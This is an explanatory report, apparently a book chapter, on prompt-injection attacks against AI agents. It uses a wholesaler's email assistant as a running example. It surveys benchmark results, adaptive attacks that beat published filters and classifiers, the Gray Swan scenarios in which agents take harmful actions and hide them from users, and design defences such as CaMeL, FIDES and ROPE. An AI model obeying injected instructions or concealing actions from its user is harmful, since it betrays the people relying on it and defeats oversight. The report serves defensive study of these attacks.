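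Some attacks must go unnoticed because detection is poor. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two detectors found only seven and five of the 100. The third found 87, but fewer than 1% of its warnings were correct.

The web studies are also biased toward crude attacks, because Google and Forcepoint searched for well-known phrases that careful attackers can avoid. A thief who wanted the wholesaler's prices would probably email the supplier address rather than publish anything, and Common Crawl doesn't contain private mailboxes.

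The effect of missing disclosure duties is the hardest to judge. Data-protection laws often require companies to report leaks of personal data, but a hotel's agreed price for mugs isn't personal data, and the wholesaler might prefer not to disclose the leak. The Alibaba Cloud prompts became public only because one developer investigated an odd error message. But disclosure duties generally don't depend on how an attacker got in, so while secrecy can explain why the public record of all attacks is incomplete, it doesn't explain why prompt injection appears there so much less often than phishing.

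Serious attacks on the open web were probably still rare in early 2026 because criminals had cheaper methods. We can't conclude the same about email, where EchoLeak and ReLeak both began, because nobody has published a comparable search for hostile instructions there. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because hijacked AI systems can now do more for attackers, who are also using agents to reduce their own costs.

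## How well do trained models, filters and human approval stop attacks?

The wholesaler must decide how far to trust its assistant without a better count of real attacks. Four common defences are available. The vendor can train the model to ignore instructions in outside text, and the wholesaler's developers can mark that text, run filters over it or over the assistant's actions, and have Dana approve important steps. All four depend on a model or a person recognising an attack, so they make attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out. Attack success rates published in 2026 range from zero to over 90%, and much of that range comes from differences between the tests.

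### Training, filters, marking and approval

Suppose an attacker emails the supplier mailbox to say that the Hotel Miramar has moved and its mugs should go to a new address.

**Training** teaches the model to rank instructions by their source, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-Mini. In *adversarial training*, developers also run an automated attacker that looks for new weaknesses as the model improves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using an attacker called GPT-Red for this. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, the rate at which its models failed to resist fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI used GPT-Red in both the training and the tests, so Astra may do worse against attackers who work differently.

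**Filters** are separate programs, usually smaller models called *classifiers*, that sort text or actions into safe and unsafe. An input classifier checks the email before the assistant reads it. An action classifier checks the tool call that would change the address and can compare it with Dana's request. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, working as a browser agent, succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards around the model and 0.5% with them.

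A filter also has to avoid flagging ordinary email. Suppose the wholesaler gets 1,000 emails a day, one of them hostile, and its filter catches 90% of hostile emails but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would see about ten false alarms and one real attack a day. They would soon want a less strict filter, which would miss more attacks.

**Marking** puts labels around outside text, like the markers in Pulipaka and colleagues' memory tests. A related method repeats Dana's request after the email, so her words come last. Marking adds almost no overhead, but the labels may have little effect on the model, as can happen with role tags.

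**Approval** means the software holds the tool call until a person accepts it. Dana would see the new address and could phone the hotel.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several inexpensive defences on five models that worked through a command line. They chose tasks on which the undefended agents were most vulnerable. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

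| Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Rewording the outside text | 41.9% |
| Marking the outside text | 25.7% |
| Warning the model about injections in its instructions | 14.3% |

A plain warning did best, but its side effects depended on the model. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate rose by 42.4 percentage points, while Gemma 3 12B's fell by 16.9 points. Rewording made two of the five models easier to attack. The two classifiers were built to catch harmful conversations, so their poor results are weak evidence about filters made for prompt injection. Nguyen and colleagues also used a fixed set of attacks, and nobody tried to get around the warning.

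### Why fixed tests mislead

Developers often test a defence on a published collection of attacks that worked on earlier models, but an attacker can study the defence and then choose an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

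The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose whichever attack method seemed most promising for each defence. Their automated methods produced many variations of an attack, measured how well each worked and built on the best ones. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 people. Two of the 12 defences mainly targeted jailbreaks. The table shows results for eight of the other ten.

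| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76% to 95% |

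On a fixed set of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%, and Meta SecAlign 2%. A buyer comparing these scores would have thought all three defences were nearly perfect. MELON's lower figure is for attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, and its higher figure is for attacks designed with full knowledge of how it worked.

Filters failed partly because many successful attacks looked like ordinary business messages. A stricter filter would have caught more of them but would also have blocked more genuine mail. On a subset of the tests, the competition's human participants together broke every case, while the automated search broke 69%.

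Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, a score showing how suspicious each attempt looked, so these figures aren't estimates of the wholesaler's risk. Someone who emails the supplier mailbox gets no such score, but an attacker can often buy access to the same model or filter and practise on it first. For that reason, the researchers don't consider a defence strong if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

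In older research on image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks didn't protect models against new ones, but training that kept generating stronger attacks did help, at least against attacks of the same kind. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red is closer to the method that helped. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them too easily for the results to show any difference between them.

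### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition held by Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts.

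In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email, fixing code or using a website. A participant could write one piece of the outside content that the agent would read next. An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. For example, the agent might have to mark an urgent email as read and then leave it out of its summary without explaining why.

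Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants attacked Gemini successfully in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus in 13. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time.

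Several conditions favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. An outsider writing to the wholesaler wouldn't know what Dana had asked for or what the assistant's tools were called. At the organisers' request, vendors also switched off any filters that normally protected their models, and most of the models ran without extra reasoning before answering. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn.

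Other choices made the rates look lower. An attempt counted even if the participant was only experimenting and never submitted the result for judging. Of the 272,000 attempts, participants submitted 67,634, and about 13% of those succeeded. The rule that the assistant had to hide the action also excluded many harmful attacks. If the Hotel Miramar's mugs go to a thief, the wholesaler loses them even if the assistant tells Dana about the new address. Counting those attacks, Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. For Opus, the published figures imply about 2% instead of 0.5%.

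The organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus, the strongest model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One participant's group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

The results call for caution because Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and advised on its design, although participants saw the models only under random false names. Participants' skill also varied widely, and a few of them found a large share of the successful attacks. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are better evidence about the methods than about the products companies use now.

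### FrontierBreach

The November 2026 results of PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark cover 22 models, including many of the newer ones. PromptArmor, which also found the Rovo and Antigravity flaws, is an AI security company that helps businesses assess the risks of their vendors' AI. It can expect more customers if the models look vulnerable, and it advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest success rates of any benchmark.

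The tests start from GDPval, an existing collection of professional tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor's software adds attacks modelled on ones the company has found in real products. The attacker's goals include stealing data and locking up files for ransom. The table shows results for nine of the models, with PromptArmor's 95% confidence intervals.

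| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% ± 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The top models' results differ only slightly. All the published percentages match whole numbers out of 210, which would fit 42 test cases run five times each. If so, attacks succeeded five times against Gemini 4 Carbon and nine times against Argon, too small a difference to show which is safer. The five successes against Carbon might even have come from a single case. But the difference between Carbon and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be chance.

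Newer models often resisted attacks better, but not always. The attack success rate fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7, but rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that lets its vendor upgrade the model automatically could end up with a more vulnerable one.

Comparing these results with those from the Gray Swan competition doesn't show that models have become easier to attack, because no model appears in both and the tests were different. The competition counted every attempt by people who were still experimenting, including beginners, while PromptArmor ran attacks that it had already developed. The competition also required attackers to hide what they had done, gave them one turn, and used short scenarios instead of long office tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% and Claude Fable 5.2's 10.0% therefore don't show that the older model is safer.

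Success rates from tests that use Gray Swan's attacks are not always comparable. OpenAI reports a rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the competition, but Astra's figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, using 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on the same attacks, measured the same way, which suggests that Astra is roughly three times as hard to break.

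### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic reports an even lower figure. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running most commands. In *auto mode*, a classifier judges each action instead, and another filter scans incoming text and warns the model about possible injections. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

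Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that most individual and team plans would start in auto mode. In October, Anthropic said auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, so the results now also matter to people who don't write code.

Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its automatic review mode, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI has since updated that mode, so the current rate may be different.

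A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If attacks really succeed with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 720 trials is (1 − *p*)^720. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^720 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42%

The ten runs of each scenario used the same attack, however, and a model that recognises an attack once will probably recognise it again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound is ten times as high:

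(1 − p)^72 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.041, or 4.1%

The right bound probably lies between the two, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. They were new to the tested models, but nobody had adjusted them to get past auto mode. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that an attacker who made such adjustments might succeed at least once in 720 attempts.

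The test is also a weak measure of the classifier. With all permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in total if each of three models faced 720 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The comparison is more informative for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with automatic review.

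In a harder test of the classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Auto mode at first missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved it, the rate fell to 7%, and the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't measure what share of harmful actions auto mode would miss in normal use.

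Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval but asks for more independent confirmation of the injection results (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Later that month, a researcher reported successful attacks on auto mode in small samples. Willison agrees, however, that these attacks didn't fit the classic definition of prompt injection (*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026).

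GPT-5.6 Sol has been through enough of these tests to show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | What the figure measures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, fixed targets | At least one success in three attempts | 0.4% |
| Trajectory Labs, with automatic review | Share of all attempts | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, full access | Share of all attempts | 19.03% |
| Gray Swan's selected attacks, reported by OpenAI | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
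| FrontierBreach | Share of test cases | 33.3% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these numbers. Results for Claude Opus 5 vary in the same way. No attacks succeeded in auto mode, but the success rate on FrontierBreach was 10.0%. The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple command-line agent and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, where only 22% still worked.

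A low attack success rate can be accidental. In the same study, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 3.2% of the time, but many of the runs stopped early because they reached a spending limit. If a run ends before the agent reads the hostile text, it doesn't test whether the agent would resist the attack.

### How carefully do people check?

Anthropic also compared the classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study but didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

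People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so someone who has approved 50 safe commands has little reason to read the next one closely.

Adding human approval to the classifier would have helped very little in this study. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that they approved. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

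The testers had less at stake than most employees because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic, which benefits when customers let its agents work for longer, does not report a matching false alarm rate. Without that rate, the 89% is an incomplete measure of the classifier's quality, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

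Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work.

Dana's approval may still help. The testers had to judge a long series of technical commands, while Dana might see one changed address a day for a hotel she knows. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people read more carefully when the question is larger and comes up less often, although a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. The wholesaler should ask for Dana's approval only for changes that matter, such as a new address or bank account, and show her the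 old value beside the new one.

Developers can also let the model decide when to ask for approval. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on which actions need the user's approval. In tests with confusing instructions and permissions, but no deliberate injections, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. However, a model that is already treating a false address as correct may not ask, so it is safer to enforce rules about the most damaging actions in ordinary software.

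### Repeated attempts

A single-attempt rate can make a model sound safer than it is, because most attackers can try again. The formula from the example of the hostile wiki page applies here too. With a success rate of 0.5%, the best result in the Gray Swan competition, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 0.39, or 39%

The table extends this calculation to other rates and numbers of attempts.

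| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If a vendor makes its model ten times as resistant, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps more against someone who writes emails by hand than against someone who has an AI agent write them.

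Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can greatly overstate the risk. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level by about the eighth. Some situations were evidently easy to exploit, while attacks on others failed all 200 times. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

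The formula can also understate the risk once an attacker has found an attack that works. When the Gray Swan organisers repeated successful attacks on the same model, those against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The attacker then has much better odds than 1 in 200 and can reuse the attack on many companies. An average rate of 0.5% can describe a model that fails randomly once in 200 attempts or one that nearly always fails against one attack in 200. An attacker can keep sending the same email to the first model but has to find a different email for the second.

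Vendors rarely publish enough for buyers to tell these cases apart. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents from around spring 2026. Anthropic reported how attack success rose with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since published attack success rates for GPT-6 Astra at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Buyers can ask vendors for success rates over repeated attempts and whether the attackers adapted to the defence.

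### Is a low rate low enough?

One view is that falling attack success rates make the risk manageable. GPT-6 Astra resists attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external injection benchmark. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their successful attacks, they succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. Companies already keep losses tolerable with spam filters and fraud checks that miss some cases. A real attacker also knows less than the competition's participants did, has to spend time on each attempt, and may find it easier to steal a password.

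The opposing view is that a persistent attacker will eventually get past any defence whose attack success rate is above zero. Gray Swan points out that its participants were still breaking models at a roughly constant rate after three weeks. Attackers can adapt to a defence once a vendor has released it, and a method that works against one company may work against every customer of the same model. The wholesaler also can't count on noticing failed attacks before one succeeds. If the assistant correctly ignores 99 hostile emails, it may never make a suspicious tool call, and the logs will then show nothing unusual before the hundredth.

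Each view is reasonable for some actions. If an attack gets the assistant to record a false delivery date, the wholesaler may spend an hour on phone calls and annoy a customer, so a filter that stops most such attempts is probably good enough. If one email can redirect a large order or change the bank account on every invoice, a 39% chance of success over 100 attempts is far too high.

Testing can't easily close that gap. To keep the chance of any success in 100 independent attempts below 1%, the success rate per attempt has to be at most about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets this standard, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a successful attack. Trajectory Labs ran 720 against each model. Even 30,000 such trials would cover only the attacks the testers thought of, so the wholesaler also needs limits on the most damaging actions that still hold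 when an attack gets past the model, the filter and Dana.

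## What can the design of the system prevent?

Ordinary software can limit an assistant's most damaging actions without judging whether an email looks hostile, so rewording the email doesn't help an attacker get past those limits. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, the input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so they recommend building agents that can do less.

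### Permissions for one task

*Least privilege* means giving a component only the access its current task needs. Dana's request about the mugs needs four permissions: to read Brandt's mail, read the Hotel Miramar's order, change that order's delivery date, and write to the hotel. The wholesaler's software could issue a temporary login with those four permissions and cancel it when the task ends. A hostile email then couldn't affect another hotel's order, or the address or price on this one.

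The software has to set the permissions before the assistant opens Brandt's email. If the assistant could request more access afterwards, the email could influence the request. Ideally, Dana would also pick the order from a list herself, because a model that searches for it might choose the wrong one.

Separate accounts for reading and writing give some of the same protection with less work. The assistant would search with an account that can't change anything, then correct the order with a second account that can change only delivery dates. Separating the accounts does little against theft, because the reading account can still read every hotel's prices.

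If the developers add the tool that runs scripts on spreadsheets, each script should run in a sandbox that holds a copy of one spreadsheet and has no stored passwords or network connection. They should also test the sandbox from the inside, since one of the ReLeak attacks got data out through Copilot's sandbox.

### Lockdown Mode

Anything the assistant is allowed to read can still leak through a link, an image or a web search. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced an optional setting meant to prevent this for users who face higher risks. The setting reached personal accounts in June.

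According to its help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* limits ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages, which should keep a URL containing private data from reaching an attacker's server. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and it can't download files for analysis. The setting also turns off deep research and agent mode, and it stops users from giving network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.

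Willison approves of using fixed rules for this, because an attacker could mislead another AI model. Willison also points out that if some people need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker trying to steal data.

Lockdown Mode leaves other risks besides inaccurate answers. Memory works as before, so a false note saved there could still remain after the conversation ends. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, also keeps its network access.

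In company workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them to block every action by apps they don't trust, and to allow write actions in trusted apps only if they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. The delivery-instructions box in the wholesaler's order database would fail that test because customers can see it. They can also see the delivery date, but it can hold very little stolen data.

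Dana wants the assistant to write to the hotel, so the wholesaler can't block all outgoing mail. It needs rules for what a message may contain and who may receive it.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to keep untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. The table applies them to the wholesaler.

| Pattern | How it works | Example | What hostile text can still do |
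|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A hotel asks about its order and gets a link to it | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Search Brandt's mail, then write to the hotel | Change the wording of the message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a simple answer, and another step combines the answers | Check 50 supplier emails for delays | Get its own email sorted wrongly |
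| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The second model finds the shipping date | Supply a false date |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The whole mug request | Supply false values to the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text that the model no longer needs | A customer's message becomes a price search and disappears before the model writes the quote | Influence the search |

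A fixed plan protects only the request it was made for. Brodt and colleagues describe attacks that get around plan-then-execute by leaving a conditional instruction in the context that takes effect after a later message from the user. The wholesaler's software therefore has to remove any content the last task added to the context, or at least keep it marked as untrusted, before the assistant plans Dana's next task.

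### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is a code-then-execute system. Its planning model sees Dana's request but none of the mail. For the mugs, it might write this program:

```
email = find_latest_mail(from="Brandt Ceramics", about="mugs")
date  = reader("What is the new shipping date?", email, type=Date)
order = find_order(customer="Hotel Miramar", item="mugs")
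set_delivery_date(order, date)
send_mail(to=order.customer_email,
          text="Brandt will ship your mugs on " + date)
```

An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches Brandt's email and passes it to the reading model, which has no tools and must answer with a date. The planning model never receives the email or the answer, and refers to the answer only by the name `date`. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the planning model can act and use private data but reads no untrusted text, while the reading model handles untrusted text but can't act.

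The interpreter also records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it compares that record with the company's policies. The wholesaler's policies might look like this:

| Value | Source | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New delivery date | Brandt's email | The supplier of the goods may set it | Allowed |
| Recipient of the message | The hotel's customer record | It must be the address on record | Allowed |
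| Text of the message | The program's wording and Brandt's date | It may contain only data that the hotel may see | Allowed |

Suppose Brandt's email also asks for the hotel's agreed prices. The reader can return only a date, and no line of the program sends prices anywhere. A new delivery address in the email would have no effect either, because the program never asks for one. But if the email gives a false shipping date, the program puts it in the order and sends it to the hotel.

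The design guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the program, and that no value reaches a tool in violation of the policies. This holds only if Dana's request is clean, the tools and the interpreter work properly, the records of where values came from are accurate, and the policies are right. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *AutoDojo* benchmark adapts its attacks to each defence, explain that rewording an injection doesn't get it past CaMeL if the policies are correct. A malicious tool would still defeat the design. The postmark-mcp package copied each email to an outsider after the tool call, so an interpreter would not have detected it.

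CaMeL's planner also has to plan every step in advance. In its original run, the assistant found the wiki page with the rule that a hotel pays no shipping if it waits more than ten days. CaMeL's planner would include that search only if it allowed for late-delivery rules without knowing how late the mugs were.

### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trustworthy, and the confidentiality label records who may see it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind.

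One version of the confidentiality label is a set of permitted readers. Suppose the support team and the Hotel Miramar may see the hotel's agreed price, while the support team and Brandt may see what the wholesaler pays for the mugs. Only people in both sets may see a message that contains both prices:

{support team, Hotel Miramar} ∩ {support team, Brandt} = {support team}

The software would block that message if the assistant tried to send it to the hotel. Integrity labels work similarly. Once Brandt's email is in the context, the context counts as untrusted, and the policies can forbid the assistant from changing orders or writing to outsiders.

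Applied strictly, that rule would end Dana's task as soon as the assistant read the email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, so the main model handles only a name like `date` and the untrusted text stays out of its context. If the main model needs information from a variable, a second model without tools can provide it in a narrow format, such as a date or "yes" or "no". The policies can treat such an answer as safer than free text.

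With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues also report that, with the policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when using GPT-4o and 16% more when using OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks off, the extra mechanisms reduced completed tasks by 6.3%, and practical attacks succeeded. The labels therefore don't stop attacks unless the software enforces policies based on them, and a company that installs such a system still has to write good policies.

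### A rule for each argument

The recipient and the body of an email need different rules. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email their boss a summary of a web page. The page has to influence the body, but it should not affect who receives the email. A policy that can only allow or block the tool call as a whole must either block the summary or let the page determine the recipient.

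Their system, PACT, checks each *argument*, meaning each value that the model fills in. It gives every argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and every role a minimum level of trust. Fixed values from the developers rank highest, followed by the user's words, tool output and outside content. A combined value keeps all its sources and gets the lowest trust level among them:

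trust(combined value) = min(trust of each part)

If the assistant builds a web address from Dana's words and a line in Brandt's email, the address has the trust level of the email. PACT would block the address from being used as a target, but could still allow it in a summary.

In *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the rules depend on the request. Before the task starts, a separate model called the router reads only the user's request and trusted account details, then chooses a rule for each sensitive argument. A rule may require the value to appear in the request, in a message from a source the user named, or in the user's records. When the agent proposes a tool call, ordinary software checks that the value matches one in a permitted source.

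ROPE guarantees that a value will not reach an argument with such a rule if it appears only in text an attacker could write. The proof assumes that the platform labels origins truthfully, that the trusted records contain only values from trusted origins, and that the list of sensitive tools and arguments is complete. A sender's name doesn't prove where an email came from, so the mail system has to verify the sender.

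An exact-match rule can reject correct values. Brandt's email gives the date as "the 14th", but the order database probably requires the month and year too. If the rule applied to the date, ROPE would refuse the assistant's correctly converted date because the email doesn't contain it in that form.

### The cost in completed tasks

Fan and colleagues compared the three designs on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attack tasks. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that the three strongest of their five models completed. The figures in brackets are the number of attacks stopped out of 27, calculated from the published percentages.

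| Model | No defence | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% (26) | 50.5% (26) | 29.9% (27) | 38.1% (27) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% (26) | 48.5% (26) | 28.9% (27) | 42.3% (27) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% (24) | 55.7% (24) | 30.9% (27) | 46.4% (27) |

CaMeL cut the number of completed tasks by a third to a half, and PACT recovered part of the loss. The results are weaker evidence about security. Two of the undefended models were compromised by only one attack, so the defences had almost nothing to stop. Even if the 27 attacks were independent trials, a defence that stopped all of them could still have a true attack success rate of up to about 10%.

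In Fan and colleagues' tests, FIDES stopped no more attacks than having no defence, although Costa and colleagues report that it stops all of them with suitable policies. The results probably differ because the policies did. Fan and colleagues were also promoting a rival system, but the AutoDojo tests match their results for CaMeL, which was the most effective defence overall and caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of five models.

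AgentDojo favours systems that plan ahead, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through, as Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn*. They built 60 tasks that all require such changes, covering online shopping, GitHub projects, and everyday activities such as managing email and paying bills. In these tasks, the agent also encounters helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The table shows results with GPT-4o for the defences that restrict an agent's actions.

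| Defence | How it restricts the agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No restriction | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes a program at the start | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Updates the rules for tool access as it works | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans at the start and checks each departure from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |

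CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in Li and colleagues' main comparison, so its perfect security score is meaningless here, because an agent that completes no tasks is hard to exploit.

The wholesaler shouldn't expect a result as bad as 0%, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan handles poorly. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which ruled out an approval step that a real company could add. The wholesaler's result depends on how many requests resemble Dana's, where only the date is unknown. Its developers could estimate this from a month of past requests.

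On AgentDyn, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% of tasks without a defense and 36.7% with ROPE, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against the agent with ROPE. The router was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the agent. With cheaper routers, the agent completed 20.0% to 23.3% of tasks, and up to 5.8% of attacks succeeded because these routers relaxed too many rules. A company can forbid the router to relax the default rules, which stopped all the attacks in the test but lowered completion with the cheaper routers to between 15.0% and 18.3%. Three of ROPE's five authors also worked on AgentDyn, so an independent test would be useful.

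### Speed and policy writing

The checks take almost no time. PACT completed 99% of its checks in under 272 microseconds, far less time than a model needs to write one sentence. Extra model calls take longer. ROPE makes one before each task, and CaMeL makes one whenever the reading model has to interpret something.

Someone also has to write the policies, deciding for each tool which arguments are sensitive and who may supply them. AutoDojo notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for every group of tasks. If the wholesaler leaves an argument off ROPE's list, it loses the guarantee for that argument.

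Generating policies automatically helps, but it produces some mistakes. PACT generated policies for 74 tools from their descriptions. On 20 real MCP tools, it gave arguments the right role 87.1% of the time and identified where values came from 77.4% of the time. It uses stricter labels when confidence is low, so some of its errors block legitimate work instead of letting an attack through. The wholesaler would still need a person to check the rules for addresses, payments and outgoing mail.

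### False data in a sound plan

None of these systems can determine whether information from a permitted source is true. Choi and colleagues found with agent data injection that false data can get past a defence that stops injected instructions.

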